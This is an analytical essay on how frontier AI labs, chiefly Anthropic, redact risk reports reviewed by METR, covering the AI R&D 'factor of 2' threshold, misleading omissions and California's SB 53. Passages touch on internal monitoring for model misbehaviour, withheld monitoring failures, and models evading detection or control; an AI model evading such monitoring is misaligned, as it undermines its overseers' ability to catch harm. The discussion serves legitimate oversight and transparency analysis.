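The material redactions in the pilot report concerned one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that would take it more than tens of minutes on its own. Anthropic based this partly on the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It redacted its evidence for that claim, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

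METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed and an estimate of how much effective compute had grown for Opus 4, but it did not publish the estimate.

The summary identifies the kind of evidence behind the claim and who has examined it, which is useful to readers who trust METR. It is less useful to others, since Anthropic could have written the same summary whether the estimate was reassuring or borderline.

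The review also led to changes in the report before the public saw it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's criticisms by then, although some of the issues in the published version were new.

### Private evidence without redactions

A reviewer's statement applies only to the version the reviewer read, and labs revise their reports. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the version of 11 February 2026 and one it received on 3 March. In a March post on the two reviews, METR said it expected the public report to be updated to match the March version in content, though perhaps not word for word. It promised a new review if changes in the public text materially affected its opinions. In the later review, *Review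 of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve the report in places.

METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development, which covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR wrote that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. However, the report's table of contents lists a redacted appendix.

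Anthropic's argument in that section relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models. Anthropic summarised the results in the report. METR had seen some of the underlying evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

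A lab can therefore withhold a great deal without redacting anything, by writing a summary from the start. The reader sees no black boxes, and the reviewer has no removed text to assess. Read literally, Anthropic's policy might not cover such a report, because it defines "significantly redacted" in terms of important information that redactions remove. Outsiders would be as unable to check the report's conclusion as if the same information had been redacted.

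METR still criticised the evidence that Anthropic did summarise. In its May 2026 review of the section, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. This criticism was more serious than any METR had made of the pilot report's redactions, and it concerned a section that had no redactions for METR to judge.

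### Which redactions a reviewer mentions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published the same month, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, but had no right to approve the final text. METR called this lack of approval rights a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

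METR's redaction summary for this report covered only redactions of information that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A footnote explains this standard, which METR acknowledged was subjective. The companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note where. Without the footnote, a reader could wrongly take the summary to mean that little was missing.

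METR also disclosed that it depends on good working relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. Either weakness would be an ordinary reason to cut a claim, but METR might have cut fewer if it did not need the companies to take part again.

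Any company could also leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. Readers can't tell from the four names whether a fifth company began the process and withdrew. Suppose that ten companies start a review and three of them have damaging evidence. If two of those three leave, readers see a serious problem at one company in eight, when the true rate among those that started was three in ten. Even if METR described all eight accurately, the public would get too favourable a picture of the industry.

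### The rules by late 2026

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to disclose its redactions and to show outside reviewers a version with "few or no" of them, so the reviewers' copy may also have gaps. Readers would benefit from knowing whether it does, because a reviewer can't judge whether a passage is material without reading it.

The policy covers only Anthropic's redactions to its own reports. METR set out its position on redactions to a reviewer's text in October 2026, in a statement of its approach to risk assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, under this approach, METR has the right to disclose whether a company used its power to redact and whether any of METR's findings depend significantly on what the company removed.

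The day after METR published its approach, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic supplies their equipment and office space. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, which METR published on 20 October, was on different terms. The reviewers had been engaged before the announcement. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the August Risk Report. Anthropic suggested changes, and METR made minor ones but kept all its conclusions.

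| METR review in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do to METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May | Internal models and non-public information from each company | Redact its own non-public information or leave silently | METR noted only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
| Anthropic on misalignment, 20 October | The internal August Risk Report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions |
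| Anthropic's research speed, 5 November | Internal data, the private Risk Report and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but redacted nothing from it, probably because METR had seen much less for that review than for the November assessment and so had fewer secrets to include. As labs give reviewers deeper access, reviews may become better informed but harder for the public to check.

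### The November assessment

METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic is the hardest case so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling its access unprecedented. The access included data on the main stages of training, the compute used in each domain, internal models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and forecasts of a future model's performance.

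The commentator Markus Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, although it gave METR more than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

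Readers can most closely follow the part of the case that uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it thought most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well.

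METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers and got 1.4. It offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The published analysis is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's judgment that the figure is around two also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz, who had not been surprised by the conclusions, took METR to be implying that it had a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. This is plausible, but the public can't tell how much stronger that argument is, or whether another reviewer would have drawn the same conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers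 at both organisations were quite uncertain about what it showed.

Readers can see some of the staff's impressions. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day and still have to wait weeks for a training run, so personal speed is a poor measure of how fast the company's models improve.

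### What METR could say about the missing evidence

METR stated that the descriptions in its text and its table of the evidence it could and could not discuss together covered every redaction important to its conclusions. This is a stronger assurance than METR gave in May, when it promised only to mention redactions it thought highly relevant.

The material Anthropic removed included the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop research from speeding up further, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration. Readers learn this conclusion without the analysis behind it. The loss is serious because an acceleration that will soon hit a limit calls for a different response from one that will continue.

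The missing evidence also bears on whether Anthropic had reached one of its own warning levels, a judgment so close that even modest evidence can change it. In a companion review published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The private version of the August report, which METR could read, was less confident on this subject than the public one.

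Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, responded to the assessment in a post on X that the Associated Press reported. According to Brinsa, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and, as Anthropic had told METR, could help other labs move faster.

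Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal." A year earlier, METR had said outright that the pilot report's redactions were justified and struck a reasonable balance. Readers needed that kind of judgment more in November, when the redactions were much heavier. But METR was in a more awkward position to give it, because Anthropic had redacted METR's own text. Only somebody else with access to both versions could judge those cuts independently.

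### Parliament asks for the full version

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to provide either the complete assessment or an explanation of each redaction.

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She did not address the redactions individually. She accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and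 called this a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess.

White began her letter by explaining that Anthropic had given METR access so that an independent organisation could assess the acceleration. She added that the company broadly agreed with METR's findings. Anthropic was in effect offering Parliament METR's judgment in place of the evidence.

Byrne did not accept the substitute. In a reply the same day, also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it privately to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the committee needed evidence to judge the risks for itself, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting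 competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's offer greatly weakens the reason White gave, because rival developers can't learn from a document they never see. Anthropic could reply that members of Parliament and their staff might leak it, or that every government with an interest in AI would then ask for the same. Both worries are reasonable, but White's letter doesn't mention them.

Byrne's first request, for an explanation of each redaction, was also harder to dismiss than it may appear. On the day it refused, Anthropic published Jared Kaplan's article, which included information on the models' progress and training compute. In October, Anthropic had named compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Evidently, it can later decide that some information of this kind is safe to publish. If a lab gives one reason for a whole set of redactions, a committee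 cannot tell which of them would still be justified on review.

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it, though he would have preferred fewer. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company for the evidence.

### How much a reviewer's word is worth

The value of a review depends on how likely the reviewer would be to object if something were wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a redacted passage contradicts a lab's conclusion. A reviewer reads the passage and raises no objection. Let r be the probability that the reviewer would have objected if the passage did contradict the conclusion, and assume the reviewer never objects without cause. The chance that the passage contradicts the conclusion is now

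0.25(1 − r) / [0.25(1 − r) + 0.75]

If r is 0.8, the chance falls from 25% to about 6%. If r is 0.4, because the reviewer has little time or is reluctant to offend the lab, it falls only to about 17%. If r is 0, the chance stays at 25%. Readers must therefore decide how far to trust METR rather than Anthropic.

Deciding whether to trust an outside reviewer is often easier than deciding whether to trust the company. METR doesn't sell AI models and gains nothing if Anthropic looks safe, and it has published unfavourable verdicts, such as the one on the February report. Anthropic said in its October update that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment. Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models, and METR used them mostly to analyse the data.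 METR discloses on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens.

METR's dependence on access is more serious than its dependence on tokens, because it can't do this work without access. A lab that dislikes one review can decline the next. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A reviewer who knows that a lab can refuse access may become more cautious even without pressure from the lab, and METR's account of its pilot shows some of this caution.

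The GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms that would make reviewers harder to ignore. Evaluators would work inside a lab continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to have the same access as the senior staff who do similar work for the lab, and warn that overly restrictive terms could keep evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. A fixed schedule would help reveal when a reviewer has left without an announcement, because the public would notice a missing report.

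Labs have a legitimate concern about whether reviewers can keep their secrets safe. In *Update on Security at METR* (2026), METR disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

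Evaluators can reduce this danger by working on the lab's own equipment, since the documents need not leave the building. Charnock and colleagues list company-managed devices and activity logs among the possible protections. But the lab could also use those logs to see which files evaluators have opened, and an evaluator investigating something embarrassing might not want the lab to know yet.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that people can rely so heavily on a reviewer's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she argues that the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors check a company's books against established standards, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and labs seldom make standardised claims that an auditor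 could prove or disprove. She thinks people can't develop good standards from opaque judgments, because they need to see the evidence and argue about it.

Her objection applies more strongly to some redactions than to others. A competent reviewer with the redacted and unredacted texts of the pilot report can determine whether Anthropic marked every cut, so the reviewer's word is good evidence on that question. It is much weaker evidence of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than before, because that is a matter of interpretation on which METR's own staff did not all agree.

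More reviewers would help with questions of interpretation if they think independently. In the example above, if two reviewers would each object with probability 0.4 and neither does, the reader's 25% falls to about 11%, compared with 17% for one reviewer. They help less if they see the same selection of documents or worry about losing the same lab's cooperation. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. But evaluators with different specialities may each examine a different part of the company, so every redacted passage could still have only one outside reader.

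## When does a stated omission mislead?

The public version of a report can give readers the wrong idea even if every sentence in it is true, and someone who has also read the full version may notice this. METR's reviewers read the full text of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and found it less reassuring than the public text about how well Anthropic monitors its models and about whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. On the second subject, the public can now compare some of the wording in the two versions.

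### Misleading without lying

The philosopher Thomas Carson gives an example of a misleading truth in *Lying and Deception* (2010). A man is selling a car that often overheats. When a buyer asks whether it overheats, the seller says he drove it across the Mojave Desert on a very hot day and had no problems. He did, but that was four years ago, and the car has overheated many times since. Carson describes half-truths as true statements that stress the facts favouring one view and ignore or play down the facts against it.

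The buyer is misled because he assumes the seller is cooperating, in Grice's sense. Mentioning the desert drive would be a strange reply unless it answered the question, so the buyer concludes that the car doesn't overheat.

According to Carson, withholding information is not always deception. A seller who never mentions that a car overheats has withheld a fact, but he deceives the buyer only if he intentionally causes the buyer to form or keep a false belief. Carson does not count misleading someone by accident as deception.

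In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that misleading someone is no better than lying to them, contrary to what many people think, though she allows exceptions for special settings such as courtrooms. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. Her visitor saw him the day before, happy and healthy, but knows that a truck has since hit and killed him. "He is well" would be a lie, whereas "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" would be true but misleading. Saul argues that the second answer is no better than the first.

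One defence of the usual view is that a listener who jumps to a conclusion is partly responsible for it. Saul replies that a mugger is just as much to blame when the victim walked carelessly through a dangerous area. The defence is even weaker for a lab's public report because readers, unlike the car buyer, can't ask a follow-up question.

### Many authors and many readers

In these examples, a single speaker knows what he or she is trying to convey, but a risk report has many authors. Suppose a researcher at Larch, the hypothetical lab, estimates that its model could break into 49% of typical office networks, and adds that the true figure may well be above half. A colleague writing the summary shortens this to "fewer than half". Someone else removes the calculation because it describes a customer's systems. None of them meant to reassure anyone, but readers of the public version will think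 the model is less capable than the researcher does.

The sentence misleads these readers, even though nobody has deceived them by Carson's definition, so it is more useful to ask what a careful reader would come to believe than what the writers intended. Intention matters once somebody points out the problem. If Larch then leaves the sentence unchanged, it is knowingly letting readers go on believing something false. Staff who know the full version may miss the problem because they fill in the missing range from memory.

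Readers also interpret the same words differently. On the day Anthropic published the August report, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that AI had significantly sped up the company's research but, in Anthropic's view, had not yet doubled its speed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) linked the same claim to a warning threshold. An investor could read the claim as news about productivity, while a safety researcher would want to know how close the company was to the threshold.

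Not everyone reads far enough to find an explanation of what is missing. In the contents list of Anthropic's public version, the executive summary begins on page 9 and the section on the scope of redactions begins on page 15.

### How a true notice can mislead

A notice can be too general to show what is missing. If Larch writes "We have left some test results out of this report", many readers will assume it means routine scores, not seven break-ins. Naming the subject can reveal the secret, which is Larch's best defence. METR had this difficulty with some of Anthropic's redactions in November. But Larch could still have told readers that the missing result was important.

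Larch might also give a true reason that did not decide the matter. Suppose it says that details of the test could help attackers. This is true, but Larch would have published them anyway if it were not about to sell the model to a hospital chain. Readers will think Larch is withholding a dangerous technique, when it is mainly protecting a sale. The people who make such a decision often have different reasons, and the company may not know which was decisive. That excuses Larch only if it lists all the reasons, rather than just the most respectable ones.

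When a lab carefully marks small redactions, readers expect it to mark large ones too. Larch could black out the addresses of its ten practice networks, label each redaction, and silently drop a page about a real network that the model had entered by mistake. A reader who saw the ten labels would assume that Larch would have labelled anything bigger. Marking small redactions is still good practice, and a lab shouldn't stop because readers draw this natural conclusion, provided it marks large omissions as well.

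Even when each redaction is justified, the remaining text can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose Larch runs ten safety tests and scores the danger from 0 to 10. Eight tests score 2 and two score 9. Larch withholds the two high scores because they would help attackers, so the average falls from 3.4 in the full version to 2 in the public one. This bias is hard to avoid, since the most alarming results are often the most dangerous to publish. Larch can reasonably answer that its overall rating takes account of all ten tests. In that case, the omission misleads only readers who work out their own rating from the published scores.

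A summary can also round in the lab's favour. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in the autumn, gave the estimated speed-up as at least 1.5 times. Grossman's apple buyer would take "at least 1.5" to mean exactly 1.5, but the phrase would also be true if the speed-up were 2 times. The defence of rounding is that every summary loses detail, and that an exact figure can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

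Rounding does more harm if it always goes in the same direction, and Anthropic's does not. According to thezvi, the company's August argument about misalignment led to a rating of "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it was uncertain. Rounding can also mislead when it hides how close a figure is to a threshold that readers care about.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public and full versions of the August report described the same estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa quotes both and reports METR's comment on the difference. The table adds an early November statement from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public.

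| Source | Who could read it | Position on the factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public August report | Anyone | AI is making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Full August report | Chosen staff and METR | The central estimate is just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR, November | Anyone | One of Anthropic's leading indicators implies 1.97, and "roughly two" would tell readers more than "less than two" |
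| Anthropic's S-1, November | Anyone | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |

The number comes from Anthropic's scaling policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall abilities advancing at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

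METR calls this an early warning threshold. It is meant to warn of a possible future in which AI systems improve themselves faster than researchers can add safeguards. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic thinks this may start to become an issue at roughly a doubling.

A company whose progress has sped up 1.97 times is in almost the same position as one at 2.03, but if both rely on what they have observed, only the second has met the policy's first condition. The words "or expect" make the threshold a little less sharp, because a company just below 2 might expect to pass it soon. Anthropic had revised the wording of this threshold since its previous risk report, and thezvi found the new version harder to parse but fine. He expects that when labs technically cross a threshold in a way that seems harmless, they will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, though he would prefer them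 to honour it. If he is right, outsiders need to know when a lab is close to a threshold as well as when it has crossed one.

The S-1 raises a similar problem, because "may imminently meet" suggests that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company had already crossed it. METR concluded more cautiously that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it.

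News coverage also gave a misleading impression of how the pace had changed. On 5 November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Readers who remembered "not yet twice as fast" from the August coverage might have concluded that progress had jumped in twelve weeks. But Anthropic's unpublished estimate in August was already just below 2x.

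### Twice as fast at what?

The public sentence was also easy to misread because it was about "research". A reader could think each researcher was getting less than twice as much done, but the policy's factor of 2 refers to the growth of the models' abilities. Cotra explains why the researchers' speed-up must be much larger than a factor of 2.

Models improve because labs use more training compute and because they find better methods. Let g be the growth that comes from compute and m the growth that comes from methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve k times as fast for total growth to double:

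g + km = 2(g + m), which gives k = 2 + g/m

Cotra estimates k at about 2.5 to 3. The formula gives these values if compute contributes 50% to 100% as much as better methods do. She uses a wider range, 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. To improve methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power, a lab would therefore need four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the lab would need perhaps ten times as much. She calls this very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

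If she is roughly right, a reader who thought Anthropic's researchers were working less than twice as fast was wrong by a factor of five or more. Anthropic could have prevented this misunderstanding by saying what had not yet doubled.

### What can be said for the sentence

Anthropic has a good defence of the accuracy of "not yet", which was its best guess. Its central estimate was below 2, and it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so by its own account the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 was less than half. By saying "yet", Anthropic also warned readers that a doubling might be coming, and SiliconANGLE's article quotes it as being "less confident" in the assessment that it had not met the threshold.

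The choice of baseline is another reason for caution. METR's November figure of about 2 compares recent progress with progress over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Suppose the company's scores rose by 10 points a year over the whole earlier period and by 12 a year in its fastest sustained stretch, and now rise by 20 a year. The speed-up is 2 by METR's comparison but about 1.7 by the policy's.

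METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the public sentence did not mislead anyone who only wanted to know whether that risk was low.

The defence is weaker on the threshold itself. A lab could write "not yet" whether it saw a 5% or a 45% chance that it had crossed the threshold, but a safety researcher or legislator would respond differently to those two probabilities. Anthropic considered it plausible that the figure was above 2, and the public sentence did not convey that.

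Commercial secrecy does little to justify Anthropic's wording. Saying the speed-up was "close to 2, and possibly above it" would reveal no training method. A competitor might put more effort into automating research if it learned that a leading lab had nearly doubled its pace, but Anthropic had already given rivals some reason to do so by publishing that the speed-up was significant. The published sentence was a half-truth about the threshold, but not about the overall level of risk.

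### The withheld monitoring examples

The other case concerns the systems Anthropic uses to catch its models misbehaving inside the company. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because the public does not know what the examples were, readers can lower their opinion of the monitoring but have little basis for deciding by how much.

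Anthropic's public version includes a detailed appendix on monitoring, with one part on how it tested the automated monitoring and another headed "Important limitations". Readers who see a list of limitations tend to assume that it gives a fair idea of how serious they are. If the descriptions are general, that assumption can be wrong even when every description is correct, because "monitoring sometimes misses things" is true both of a system that misses one incident in a hundred and of one that misses half.

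Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. A detailed account of a monitoring failure could show an attacker, or a later model trained on the published report, how to avoid detection. Anthropic also published the finding itself, so the public learned what conclusion the withheld examples supported.

Despite this finding, the reviewers' best guess was that the report was right that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. The weakness in monitoring therefore mattered less for the July models than it might for later ones. As models become more capable, a lab has to rely more on catching misbehaviour.

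### The surprise test

The same question applies to any notice and the text around it. Would a careful reader of the public version, knowing that something is missing, be surprised by the full version in a direction that matters?

Whether a stated omission misleads depends on how sceptical the reader is. Milgrom's extremely sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the full version could never be an unpleasant surprise and every notice would pass the test. A reader who ignores notices would be surprised so often that few notices would pass. The test needs a reader between these two, who has already adjusted for the gap as much as the notice justifies. The direction of a surprise matters if it would change a decision, such as whether to use a model or call for a pause.

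OpenAI's GPT-4 notice largely avoids misleading readers about the facts it listed as withheld. A careful reader knew that the model's size and training compute were missing, and OpenAI published no figures for either. The true numbers might have surprised people who had guessed, but it is not clear that a larger or smaller number would have been worse news. It is harder to judge whether the notice misled readers about the training data, because evidence of bias or pirated books would have mattered to many of them, and outsiders don't know what the full account contains.

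The notice is more misleading about its reasons. A reader who assumed competition and safety mattered equally would have been surprised the next day, when Sutskever said competition mattered more. The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to defer to a lab that cites safety.

The "factor of 2" sentence fails the test on the threshold. Suppose a careful reader took it to mean a speed-up of between 1.3 and 1.9 times, and gave a 10% chance that Anthropic had already passed 2. The full version might raise that chance to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but some experts did have low expectations. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

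Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's November findings and changed his views only slightly. He thinks anyone who had to change theirs a lot had made a mistake beforehand, since people inside the labs had been warning publicly about the pace of progress. This is a fair objection to the test, because a surprise can be the reader's own fault, but it is less convincing when the surprised readers include professional evaluators. However, these readers were reacting to evidence that went beyond the August report, including results from newer models, so their surprise is only indirect evidence about the August wording.

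The public version also fails on monitoring, though perhaps by a smaller margin. Thezvi, an attentive reader, already doubted that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, and the withheld examples would have confirmed his doubts. But they could have shocked someone who relied on the monitoring appendix.

If careful readers adjust correctly for what a lab leaves out, the full versions of its reports should turn out worse than they expected about as often as better. A single bad surprise therefore doesn't show that the lab is slanting its reports. Suppose a reviewer checks 12 redactions of similar importance and finds that nine were worse than expected. If each were equally likely to be better or worse, nine or more would be worse about 7% of the time, so the reviewer would have some reason for suspicion but no proof.

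The August report contains two surprises, both for the worse. Redacted evidence can also help a lab's case, as it did in METR's review of the 2025 pilot report, but reviewers have more reason to mention it when it weakens the case.

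## What does the law require of a lab that withholds?

Whether a lab breaks the law by withholding information depends on where it does business, how large it is and whether it has sold shares to the public. California has rules on redactions in AI safety documents, and New York modelled its law on them. The European Union lets labs publish fairly little but entitles its regulator to much more information. Under US securities law, a company can often stay silent, but it can be penalized for a statement that misleads by leaving something out.

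### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious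 crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

These grounds are narrower than the ones Anthropic has used voluntarily. Its notices cover information that is "commercially sensitive or proprietary", and not all such information is a trade secret. California's list also omits the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's November assessment, which was that the details could help other developers move faster. To use that reason under SB 53, a lab would have to argue that the details were trade secrets or that faster AI progress endangers public safety.

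SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief does not protect a lab that had no reasonable basis for it.

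The ban covers more than the redaction rules, which apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. SB 53 does not require public risk reports like the ones Anthropic issues every few months, so the redaction rules do not apply to them. The ban is not limited to required documents, and a lab could break it in a blog post.

A large developer that violates these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also describe their redactions, but the penalty does not apply to them.

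### What California left open

The California Legislature did not specify how detailed a description of a redaction must be. Larch, the hypothetical lab whose model broke into practice networks, could arguably comply by writing "test results, withheld to protect public safety", without disclosing that the results had passed its own alarm threshold. A developer may also give a vaguer description if a fuller one would defeat the purpose of the redaction. This exception is sensible because some descriptions would reveal the secret, but the lab itself decides when it applies.

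SB 53 also leaves it unclear whether one notice can cover every redaction in a document. The statute refers to the justification of "the redaction", which suggests that each redaction needs its own description. On that reading, a general notice that cites misuse "or" commercial sensitivity, as Anthropic's does, would not be enough in a document that SB 53 requires.

SB 53 does not require anyone to compare the redacted and unredacted versions. The lab must keep the full text but does not have to send it to anybody. The attorney general could demand it during an investigation, but would first need some reason to look. An earlier draft of the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. Those auditors might have compared the versions, but the final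 law does not require audits. California has since adopted separate laws on AI audits, which the governor's office calls the first such standards in the nation, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Standards for auditors help with redactions only if auditors can also read the unredacted report.

Employees can partly substitute for an outside check on what a lab withholds. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the law and report it to the attorney general. Some of these employees will have read both the redacted and unredacted documents, so they can tell what was withheld.

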